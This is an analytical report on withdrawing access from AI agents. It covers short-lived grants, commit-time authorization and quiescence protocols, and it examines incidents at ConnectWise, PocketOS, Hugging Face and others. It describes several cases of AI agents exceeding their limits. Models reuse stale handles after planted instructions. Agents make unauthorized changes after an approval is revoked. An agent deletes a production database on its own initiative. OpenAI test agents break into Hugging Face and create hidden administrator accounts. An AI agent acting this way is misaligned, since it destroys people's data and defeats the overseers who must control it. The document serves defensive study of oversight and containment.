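PORTICO runs the tests itself, so the agent can't end or extend a grant by claiming a result. It also accepts as events a phase change in the software that manages the work and a decision by an authenticated person. The agent needs a new accepted event to reopen a closed grant. PORTICO must also recheck the handle immediately before a write takes effect, because the grant could close while the write is in transit.

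*Lingering Authority* isolates the effect of withdrawing grants by comparing PORTICO with a version that starts with the same access and makes the same grants at the same turns, but never withdraws them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent tried to reread a file after its subtask had ended, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed them. In six further cases, a model followed planted instructions to reuse an old handle to change a file, change the version history or make a network request. PORTICO blocked all six, and the other version carried them out.

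A system that never withdraws handles will always accept old ones, so the comparison mainly confirms that PORTICO does what its design specifies. The tests were small and controlled, and the paper treats repeated runs as checks on reproducibility, not as independent samples. The tests don't show how often an agent would misuse leftover access in ordinary work.

The results give some idea of how much these limits on access reduce task completion. On a larger set of coding tasks, agents succeeded 21% of the time when restricted to their starting access, 87% with requestable grants, and 97% with a fixed list of permitted tools and files. In a supplementary test on real code repositories, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, while the version that never withdrew access completed all 42. Some grants had closed too early, some contracts offered no way to reopen them, and some agents never asked again.

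It is less clear whether removing old handles from the model's view helps. A variant that still showed the agent a broad choice of actions, but applied the same checks when the agent tried one, was just as safe. It blocked more attempts than PORTICO in one group of tests (84 against 67) but fewer in another (39 against 48).

### Objections to short grants

**Automatic renewal lets a bad agent keep its access.** With five-minute tokens, a planner that inserts bugs can renew 288 times a day. Expiry ends its access only if the issuer refuses a renewal, so the issuer should check each time that the job is still open and that nobody has flagged the agent. In 1989, Gray and Cheriton pointed out a related waste, that a workstation that renews its leases in advance keeps doing so while idle. If agents renew only when they have work to do, access that everybody has forgotten expires without a review.

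**A long enough issuer outage stops every agent.** If agents renew at the last moment, half of them lose access within two and a half minutes of a failure and the rest within five. Renewing halfway through each token's life leaves every agent at least two and a half minutes, so a shorter outage stops nobody. This raises the load on the issuer from 33 renewals a second to 67. A stolen token also stays valid longer, 3.75 minutes on average instead of 2.5, because it is always stolen in the first half of its life. The repository could accept expired tokens during an outage, as browsers accept certificates whose revocation status they can't check, but an attacker who took down the issuer could then keep using an old token.

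**Long tasks outlast their tokens.** A six-hour job with five-minute tokens needs about 72 renewals, and one failed renewal could leave the job half finished. The program around the language model can renew tokens in the background and retry, so the model never has to handle them. That program needs a longer-lived credential, which Ana has to protect, but it sends this credential only to the issuer. If the repository saves a group of changes all together or not at all, a token that expires partway through leaves the old version intact.

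**Frequent approvals tire reviewers.** If one agent needed Ana's approval every five minutes, she would make 96 decisions in an eight-hour day. With ten agents, she would make 960, and she would soon approve requests without reading them. Tying grants to subtasks reduces the number of requests, and deciding routine requests in advance in a written contract leaves Ana the unusual ones.

The contract then has to be right. In *Lingering Authority*, leaving out the rule for the second file made the timeout task impossible, and a mistaken rule for the packaging notes let the agent read them. Eight templates covered all 70 test tasks, which suggests that people wouldn't have to write each contract from scratch. However, the tasks and templates came from the same project. The study didn't measure how long contracts take to write or review, or whether two people would write the same contract for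 a given task.

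## What continues after a credential is revoked

Suppose Ana's company uses tokens that expire after five minutes, and the repository checks each one for revocation. At 10:05 Ana revokes the planner's token, and the repository rejects the planner's next request. But some of the work the planner has started since 9:00 no longer needs that token.

| What the planner left behind | Why it still works | What ends it |
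|---|---|---|
| A job in a build service's queue, which will rewrite the links in 400 files at 10:20 | The build service checked the token when it accepted the job, and will write to the repository from its own account | Somebody deletes the job, or the repository refuses the write |
| A task that updates `docs/` every night at 2:00 | The scheduler has its own credential | Somebody deletes the task |
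| A token for the formatting service, which the planner got in exchange for its own | The authorization server may not link the two tokens | The token expires, or Ana revokes it as well |
| A request to merge a branch once its tests pass | The repository approved the merge at 10:03 | The repository cancels the merge or checks again before merging |

Only the exchanged token would expire within five minutes. The nightly task could run for years. Shutting down the planner's program wouldn't stop any of the four, because they are all on other machines.

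### Cancelling a task

Ana could also cancel the tasks that the planner gave to other agents, using either MCP or Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to assign tasks to one another. But Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a cancellation is only a request under both protocols. In MCP, it changes the task's recorded state, but the work itself may take longer to stop. In A2A, the agent that receives the request tries to cancel the task but doesn't guarantee that everything has stopped. Ana could receive a reply that the worker's task is cancelled, and the worker's write could still reach the repository a second later.

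Zhu and Wang consider this necessary because a remote agent may already have done something it can't undo. The effect of a cancellation depends on when it arrives. A worker that hasn't accepted the job can drop it. After accepting the job, the worker may have put work in a queue, and later it may have given the formatting service a credential. Near the end, the cancellation may not arrive before the final write. Zhu and Wang also cite tests of agent frameworks in which work continued after a cancellation or a timeout, or ran a second time.

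### Checking permission when a change takes effect

Three of the four leftovers will eventually try to change the repository, which could check permission again at that point. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this commit-time authorization. "Commit" here means the moment any change becomes lasting, including when a message is sent or an account is updated.

Many services check that a resource is still in the expected state just before they change it, but this check doesn't show whether the permission is still valid. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent prepares to deploy software, and the owner then withdraws the only approval. The software and its destination haven't changed, so the check passes, and the agent reports success for a deployment that is no longer approved.

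Under commit-time authorization, the service requires all of the following when it makes the change:

1. A grant that covers this exact change is still in force.
2. The facts behind the approval still hold. For example, the file is still at the version Ana saw.
3. Any steps that had to come first, such as tests, have finished.
4. The request has the same target, operation and content as the approved change.
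5. Nobody has cancelled the line of work that the request came from.

All five statements must belong to the same approval. Suppose Ana gives the planner approval 3 to change a guide that is at version 7. A colleague then edits the guide, making it version 8. Ana gives approval 4 for changing version 8 and later revokes it, but forgets to revoke approval 3. If the repository checks separately for a live approval and for an approval that names the current version, approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second. The planner can then change version 8, although no live approval covers that change. To prevent this, the services that supply the evidence sign each statement together with the approval it belongs to, and the repository rejects statements from different approvals when they are presented together.

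One complete approval is enough, so the repository can still accept the change if the release agent has its own approval for it.

The check and the write must also happen as a single operation, because otherwise Ana could revoke the approval between them. This is easy if the repository stores the approvals itself. If another service stores them, that service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact change, and the repository uses it up as it makes the change.

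Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for three agent products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In five of them, an approval remained usable after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. So comparing the request with the approved change (item 4) would matter even if nobody revoked anything.

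He also tested whether agents would stop by themselves. Five language models worked on 18 tasks in which an approval or another relevant fact could change partway through, and their instructions stated the authorization rule. When they weren't notified of the update, all five mostly completed the tasks by making unauthorized changes, even when one of their tools could have revealed the problem. With a timely notice, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorized changes, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Ana therefore can't rely on telling the planner that it has lost its access, especially if she suspects it of inserting bugs.

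Checks in the receiving service did better. In one experiment, coding agents fixed a bug and then tried to publish the fix after the owner had withdrawn permission. A service that checked only the state of the software published the fix in all 12 cases, while one that also checked permission at commit published it in none. In 11 of those 12 cases, the agents instead published to a test environment for which they had separate permission, as their instructions allowed. The checks added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

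These checks won't stop Ana's queued job unless the company requires the job to include a reference to the planner's grant and sets the repository to refuse jobs without one. A check of the build service's account alone would pass, because that account is still valid at 10:20. Santos-Grueiro's guarantees also don't cover changes that reach their target by a route without the check, or facts that the policy's author forgot to list.

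### Root-scoped quiescence

A check at the repository stops each late write when it arrives, but doesn't tell Ana whether more are on the way. She may want to know this before she tells her colleagues that the incident is over. Zhu and Wang designed a protocol to answer the question for one original grant, which they call the root. In Ana's case, this is her grant to the planner. The root is quiescent when nothing that depends on it can cause a new change at any of the services the protocol covers. The protocol works as follows:

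1. **Retire the root.** A ledger marks Ana's grant as retired, and from then on nobody can issue, pass on or widen authority under it. In the same transaction, the ledger fixes a list of every service and message channel that work under the grant could reach, and a list of the messages already on their way.
2. **Put up barriers.** Each listed service installs a barrier at the point where it makes its last decision to accept a change. It then refuses every later change that relies on the retired grant. Services hear about the retirement at different times, so the build service might accept a change after 10:05 but before its own barrier is up. It has to sign a receipt for each of these, showing that it accepted the change first.
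3. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message has a unique number. The record of its sending has to match exactly one record of what happened to it, which is that the recipient accepted it, a barrier refused it or it expired.
4. **Combine the reports.** Each service signs a report, and a separate program checks that the reports refer to the same retirement and that nothing is missing.

The message records are necessary because accurate reports can still miss work in transit. Suppose the worker sends a job to the build service and then reports that it has nothing left to send. Just before the job arrives, the build service reports that it has nothing waiting. Both reports are correct, but neither includes the job.

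The protocol can give three answers:

| Answer | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every listed service has a barrier, and records account for all earlier work and messages | The scheduler has deleted the nightly task, and the repository and build service have sent complete reports |
| Not quiescent | Something specific could still act under the grant | The nightly task is still on the scheduler |
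| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The formatting company hasn't replied |

An answer never becomes "quiescent" just because time runs out. If the formatting company offers no way to query its systems, install a barrier, enforce an expiry or get a receipt, the answer remains "indeterminate" however long Ana waits.

"Quiescent" also doesn't mean that nothing more will happen. If the repository made its last check on the merge at 10:03, the merge can still go ahead after the barrier is up. Ana will have a receipt for the merge, but she will have to undo it herself.

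As under VERA's rule, the worker can continue if the release agent's grant supports it. The system records every minimal set of grants that would be enough, and which set the worker is using. There are two sets of one grant each if either agent's grant is enough, or one set of two grants if Ana's company requires both. This covers the joint approvals that VERA can't handle. To continue, the worker has to switch in one step to a set without the retired grant, and its remaining work must stay exactly the same. If that work could change, the worker could carry out new requests from the planner under the release agent's name.

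Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 scenarios, and all 17 had the expected outcome. In three of them, cancelling the task alone or retiring the root alone did not stop a change that was already scheduled. When the system also had a barrier, it refused the change, including after a restart and when an outdated process tried to make it. A separately written checker accepted the records of all 17 runs. It also rejected 44 records whose meaning Zhu and Wang had changed, even though they had recomputed the hashes to match.

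Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios and chose the expected outcomes, and no live provider took part. The results suggest that the prototype follows its own rules, and that retiring a grant without barriers isn't enough. They don't show that commercial queues, schedulers and cloud platforms could install the barriers, or that their providers would agree to. The protocol also needs a complete list of services in step 1. If the planner found a way to act through a service that isn't on the list, Ana could be told "quiescent" while that service was still making changes.

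### The ConnectWise Cloud Backup compromise

In October 2026, customers of the software company ConnectWise had to deal with access that the company couldn't check for them. An intruder had obtained the credentials of the application behind its Cloud Backup product, formerly called SkyKick, which copies email, files and other data that organisations store in Microsoft 365. To copy this data, the application had broad permissions in each customer's tenant, the separate area that Microsoft 365 gives every organisation.

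CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that Microsoft attributed the attack to a group linked to China. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that the FBI's alert of 13 November refers to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customer tenants. Microsoft said that most of the group's wider campaign failed, but that at many organisations the group gained high-level access that could survive a cleanup.

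ConnectWise shut off Cloud Backup on 17 October, according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*, and by 19 October it had reset every account and credential in the affected environment. But ConnectWise warned in its *Latest Advisories* (2026) that these steps did not remove access the intruder might already have set up inside customers' tenants. ConnectWise could not see into those tenants and couldn't tell whether anyone had entered a particular one, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026).

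In one tenant, the security company Huntress found that the intruder had added credentials to two unrelated applications, both set to last until 2028. Cancelling ConnectWise's credential did not affect them because they belonged to other applications. Expiry gave little protection, since the intruder had chosen the date. If Ana's planner had permission to create access keys, it could likewise create one under another name that lasts for years. A cascade that follows recorded delegations would miss this key unless the repository had recorded that the planner created it.

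Only the customers could look for these additions, and ConnectWise told them to review each tenant's sign-in records, applications, credentials and permissions. The FBI advised organisations to preserve their logs before revoking unauthorized credentials, but without delaying urgent containment, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026). The FBI also recommended checking logs back to at least 1 October for activity related to ConnectWise. Similarly, if Ana deletes a suspicious key straight away, she may lose the record of when it was created and what it did, whereas disabling the key stops it and keeps the record.

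The shutdown also cut off legitimate backups, and customers who relied on the service went at least 11 days without a new one. On 28 October, ConnectWise began restoring the service with a new application that uses short-lived tokens instead of stored secrets. Backups resumed for each tenant only after an administrator authorised the new application. ConnectWise told customers to verify that backups were working again and not to switch the old applications back on.

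Microsoft fixed a flaw in one of its cloud services on 19 November, but the fix didn't invalidate credentials that someone might have copied earlier. That month, ConnectWise, which was potentially affected, found no sign of misuse but replaced the keys that its partners used for two of its programming interfaces. The old keys stopped working, and automated jobs that used them could fail until the partners installed new ones.

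*The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem*, an opinion article about the case in Eurasia Review, proposes that customers rehearse disconnecting a supplier. They would revoke its access, then use their own logs instead of the supplier's assurances to check whether existing tokens, newly created credentials, privileged roles and open sessions still work. Ana could do the same with a spare agent. She would have it queue a job, schedule a task, exchange a token and create a key, then revoke its access and watch for further writes. The test would have to run past 2:00 the next morning to catch the scheduled task.

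## Fast revocation or a complete list: which contains a misbehaving agent

A rehearsal with a spare agent would show Ana where her defences are weak, but she probably can't fix everything at once. She could revoke access faster, keep better records of who has it, or give her agents less access to begin with. Security specialists disagree about which matters most.

### Revoke faster, review more or grant less

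The argument for fast revocation is that a misbehaving agent does more damage the longer it keeps its access. GitGuardian argues this in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. It says attackers' agents can use a leaked key within minutes, so a company that handles leaks through a ticket queue and a weekly maintenance window will always be too late. It wants companies to replace and revoke keys automatically. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked keys, so it has an interest in making the problem sound urgent.

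The case for review is that nobody can revoke a grant they don't know about. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point comes close to this position in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. He wants each agent to have its own account, narrow permissions, baseline of normal behaviour and live audit trail. GitGuardian's procedure depends on review too. Before replacing a key, a company has to find out which programs use it, or the change may cause an outage. Afterwards, it has to search the logs for keys, accounts and roles created with the old key.

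Others would start with narrower grants, because some harm happens before anybody can review or revoke access. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, told ITPro that the PocketOS deletion, described below, was an access control failure, not a model hallucination. In its technical report on a break-in by its own agents, OpenAI also defends least privilege, the rule that each program should get only the access it needs, but adds that no company should assume any single control is fully robust. Miller, Donnelley and Karp likewise combined narrow authority with a way to assign blame in Horton, because some damage can't be repaired.

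### A rough model of the harm

These positions concern different parts of the same sum:

harm ≈ r × (D + F + R + P) + U

- r is the rate at which the agent does repairable damage.
- D is the time until somebody detects the problem.
- F is the time it takes to find the agent's grants.
- R is the time until the revocation takes effect.
- P is the time until pending work ends.
- U is the damage that nobody can undo.

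Suppose Ana's planner inserts six bad changes a minute. She notices after six hours and takes 30 minutes to find its grants. Its five-minute tokens last another 2.5 minutes on average, and a job it had queued then keeps going for another 15 minutes. The total is 407.5 minutes, or 2,445 bad changes. The table shows the effect of each improvement alone, and how the results would differ if an alarm had alerted her after one minute.

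| What Ana improves | Bad changes if she notices after six hours | Bad changes if she notices after one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,445 | 291 |
| Revocation takes effect immediately | 2,430 | 276 |
| She already has a complete list of grants | 2,265 | 111 |
| The planner has no pending work | 2,355 | 201 |
| The planner can make only one change a minute | 408 | 49 |

Immediate revocation prevents 15 bad changes in either column, because her tokens were already short-lived. A complete list prevents 180. That is 7% of the damage when she notices late and 62% when she notices early, so better records prevent a larger share at a company that already has good alarms. Immediate revocation matters far more at a company that changes its keys once a week, because the average wait is then three and a half days, in which the planner could make 30,240 bad changes.

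The figures are invented, and the model is simplified. The rate is rarely constant, since a queued job might rewrite 400 files at once. Ana can also revoke the planner's own token as soon as she notices and look for other grants afterwards, so F delays only the revocation of access she doesn't yet know about.

Even then, Ana doesn't always need a list. A caretaker, an seL4 revocation or a ban on an ancestor's identifier cuts off everybody who got access through the planner's grant, including those she doesn't know about. These methods work because that access depends on a grant she controls, so they don't remove access with a separate origin, such as a copied key or an account that the planner created under another name. The secrets that intruders planted after the ConnectWise compromise were of this kind. To remove such access, Ana must either have a record of it or revoke everything the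 planner could have touched, including access that other people need.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database in spring 2026. ITPro reports the account that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem on its own initiative and used an API token to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. That one call, which Crane said took nine seconds, deleted the live database and the backups stored on the same volume.

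When Crane asked the agent about the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed this would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. A model produced that explanation afterward, so it is weak evidence of why the agent made the call.

In this case, almost all of the harm was in U. Faster revocation would have made no difference, because nobody had a reason to revoke the token until the deletion. Even if Railway had checked for revocation at every call, it would have found the token valid and carried out the request.

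A review of the token's scope might have prevented the deletion by showing that an agent doing test work could use a token that could delete live data. But the review would have had to happen before that afternoon and cover tokens as well as staff accounts. Somebody would then have had to replace the token with one limited to the test environment, which assumes Railway could issue one. Rose's separate account for the agent would also have helped if it had come with fewer permissions. With the same permissions, it would only have made it easier to see in the log which program deleted the database.

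A delayed delete would have worked even without any review. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted data for 48 hours, but its API deleted data immediately. After the incident, Railway recovered the data and changed the API to match the dashboard, with an option to undo a deletion at once. If an agent now made the same mistake with the same token, the owner could reverse it, so the damage would move from U to the repairable part of the sum. Had the API already worked this way, PocketOS would have lost some hours of service instead of facing the loss of its records.

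This protection works only if the agent cannot skip the delay or empty the store of deleted data, and if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours. That is easy for a database that customers use all day but harder for an archive that the company opens once a year. A delay on deletions also does nothing about an email or a payment that has already gone out.

Crane also complained that Railway's API hadn't asked for confirmation. A confirmation step might not have helped if the agent could have confirmed the deletion itself, since by its own account it had assumed that the deletion was safe. Asking a person would have been safer, and a company could avoid tiring its reviewers by reserving such approvals for actions that can't be undone.

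### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts, so readers can compare when each noticed the problem and what it did.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | The first of the agents' actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 11 | The compromise of Hugging Face's systems begins, by OpenAI's dating |
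| 13 | The last recovered action |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about credentials it has found, and the companies see that the incidents are connected |

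Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a summary of Hugging Face's timeline, which says the company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions spanning four and a half days, an average of 2.7 a minute. Not all of them were harmful, and some took place on other companies' machines, so the count gives only a rough idea of r.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a system that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged the compromise by connecting separate signals. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but their severity wasn't raised as it should have been and nobody had connected them. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a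 responder within minutes on any day.

By noze's daily counts, the agents took 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July and about 5,000 over the next two days. If Hugging Face had cut them off at the end of Saturday, it would have prevented 29% of the total. To prevent more, somebody would have had to respond during Saturday.

The last action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. Cutting access doesn't require a list of stolen credentials, so it can happen early in a response. The company also had to keep the agents from returning, so it revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution.

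The precaution was sensible because a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that a more careful analysis later recovered. If Hugging Face had relied on that search, it could have left the rest in force. Replacing secrets without proof of theft is deliberate over-revocation, which makes up for an incomplete list. It takes more work, and programs that still use an old secret may stop working. Neither measure could recover information that the agents had already read, including five datasets.

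Hugging Face had contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The connection to OpenAI emerged a week after the last recovered action. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports the account OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. In that account, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, and realised that its own agents were responsible.

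OpenAI's technical report supports this account. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. This suggested a single incident, as did the appearance of the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers in Hugging Face's own investigation.

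The match was possible because Hugging Face could still tell which credentials it had replaced and why. This gives Ana another reason to disable a suspicious key instead of deleting it.

Revoking credentials at Hugging Face protected Hugging Face but didn't stop the agents elsewhere. They were still active in OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, six days after their last recovered action in the Hugging Face case. Only OpenAI could stop them there, and it ended the evaluation after its own alert. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

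OpenAI's cleanup also shows why a complete list matters. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created. Revoking the credential that created an account doesn't necessarily remove the account, so the responders had to find all 22. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down. They later found another version still running with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI doesn't say that this version did anything wrong, but its list of what to switch off had been incomplete for six days.

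The intrusion strengthens the case for both faster detection and better records. It is weaker evidence that revocation itself was too slow, because neither company reports that the agents kept working for long after someone decided to cut them off.

### Restricting an agent on suspicion

Hugging Face had signals before it knew what was wrong, as companies often do. Revoking access because of a doubtful alert can stop useful work, so staff have a reason to wait. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes restricting the agent in the meantime without revoking its credentials.

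Their model keeps two sets of permissions for each agent on a delegation path. D is the most that the path allows, and E is what the agent may use at the moment. E can shrink when a trusted monitor reports a problem, but it can never exceed D. Suppose a monitor flags Ana's planner:

1. The worker asks to change a file for a job that came from the planner. The system looks up the path behind the request and finds the flagged planner on it.
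2. It applies the restrictions that Ana's policy sets for this situation. The policy might let the worker read the file in an isolated environment and refuse the change.
3. The worker makes a separate request for the release agent's job. The planner isn't on that path, so the system handles the request as usual.

Restrictions can also pass up the chain. If the formatting service sends the worker a file with hidden instructions, the system can reassess the parts of the planner's job that depend on that file without affecting the planner's other jobs. If a status report that the policy requires is missing or out of date, the system refuses the request.

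In the harm model, this lowers r while Ana investigates. It also lets her act sooner, because a false alarm delays an edit instead of breaking a chain of grants. But someone who can trigger false alarms could stall her agents. Khan and Syed treat detection as a separate problem and don't assume that completed actions can be reversed. They support the design with formal rules and worked examples but have not tested it on running agents. The design would not have helped PocketOS, where there was no warning before the call.

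### A leaked secret and five minutes

Microsoft reported a much faster attack on 5 November 2026. An AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found an application's secret and signed in with it. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was copying data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service that stores passwords and keys. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that this was one observed case, not an average. GitGuardian links the attack to ARTEX, an open-source tool that attackers have adopted, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

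Other reported attacks took longer. In one described by Google, attackers got from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes (Help Net Security, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, 2026). In another, which Microsoft attributes to a group aligned with the Chinese state, this took just under three hours (Help Net Security, *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*, 2026).

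To stop the five-minute attack, a person would have had to read an alert, identify the application involved and revoke the secret before the copying began. Few teams could do that, so the case supports GitGuardian's call for automatic revocation. But an automatic system must first detect the misuse, and GitGuardian points out that a sign-in with a valid secret looks like an application's normal work and doesn't trigger controls designed to spot failed logins.

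Attackers' agents may be easier to notice than careful human intruders. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks such tools "trade stealth for speed" and generate heavy traffic, though it warns that future ones may be quieter. Microsoft considers the agents' bursts of rapid requests a better signal than any fixed signature. Watching for heavy traffic would help much less with an agent like Ana's planner, which sends many legitimate requests every day.

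The five minutes also leave out the time before the search began, when the secret was already public and its owner could have revoked it without racing anyone. That delay can last for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Cutting an automatic system's response from one minute to one second would make no difference to those secrets if the system never learned about them.

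Owners may also wrongly believe they have dealt with a leak. When a developer deletes a secret from a file, the older version stays in the repository's history, and the secret works until somebody revokes it. GitGuardian tested an agent on a simulated repository containing nine planted secrets. The agent found eight in every run in which it investigated, including one that was deleted in the change after it was added. The agent refused to use them, so the test measured only discovery.

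Searching one's own code for live secrets is a kind of access review, and it could have prevented the attack if the owner had done it in time. A short expiry date might also have prevented it, depending on how long the secret had been public. Infobae reports that Microsoft also recommends using managed identities, which let an application prove its identity without a secret in its code, and granting only the permissions a task needs, because a thief can reach whatever the application could.

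Once the agent had copied the contents of the vault, the owner had to revoke the original secret and also replace every password and key that the application could read. A company can recover faster if it can quickly work out the stolen identity's effective permissions, because they determine what it has to fix.

Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a case at Barracuda in which an attack began with an unused cloud key and reached about ten accounts in 44 hours before anybody detected it. The case would be a good argument for review, because a review of usage logs could have identified the key as idle, but the account is second-hand and its origin is unclear.

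### The limits of these cases

These incidents became known because something went wrong. If a narrow token stops an agent from deleting a database, or an automatic system revokes a leaked key before anyone uses it, there is usually no news story, so these cases can't show how often each defence works or how often agents misbehave.

Most of the accounts also come from interested parties. Crane, Railway, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had a reputation to protect, although OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. GitGuardian, Check Point and Keeper Security sell security products. Nobody reran any of the incidents with different defences, so every statement about what would have helped, including those above, is an untested judgement.

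The cases also differ from Ana's. In the Hugging Face and Microsoft cases, agents used credentials that their owners had never meant them to have, and at PocketOS, one agent made one call. None of the published accounts describes a company that gave an agent access, let it pass that access to others, and then had to choose which grants to withdraw, so they offer no evidence on whether a cascade would have cut off too many agents or too few. The harm in every case also became obvious within days, while a planner that inserts one subtle bug a week might go unnoticed for much longer.
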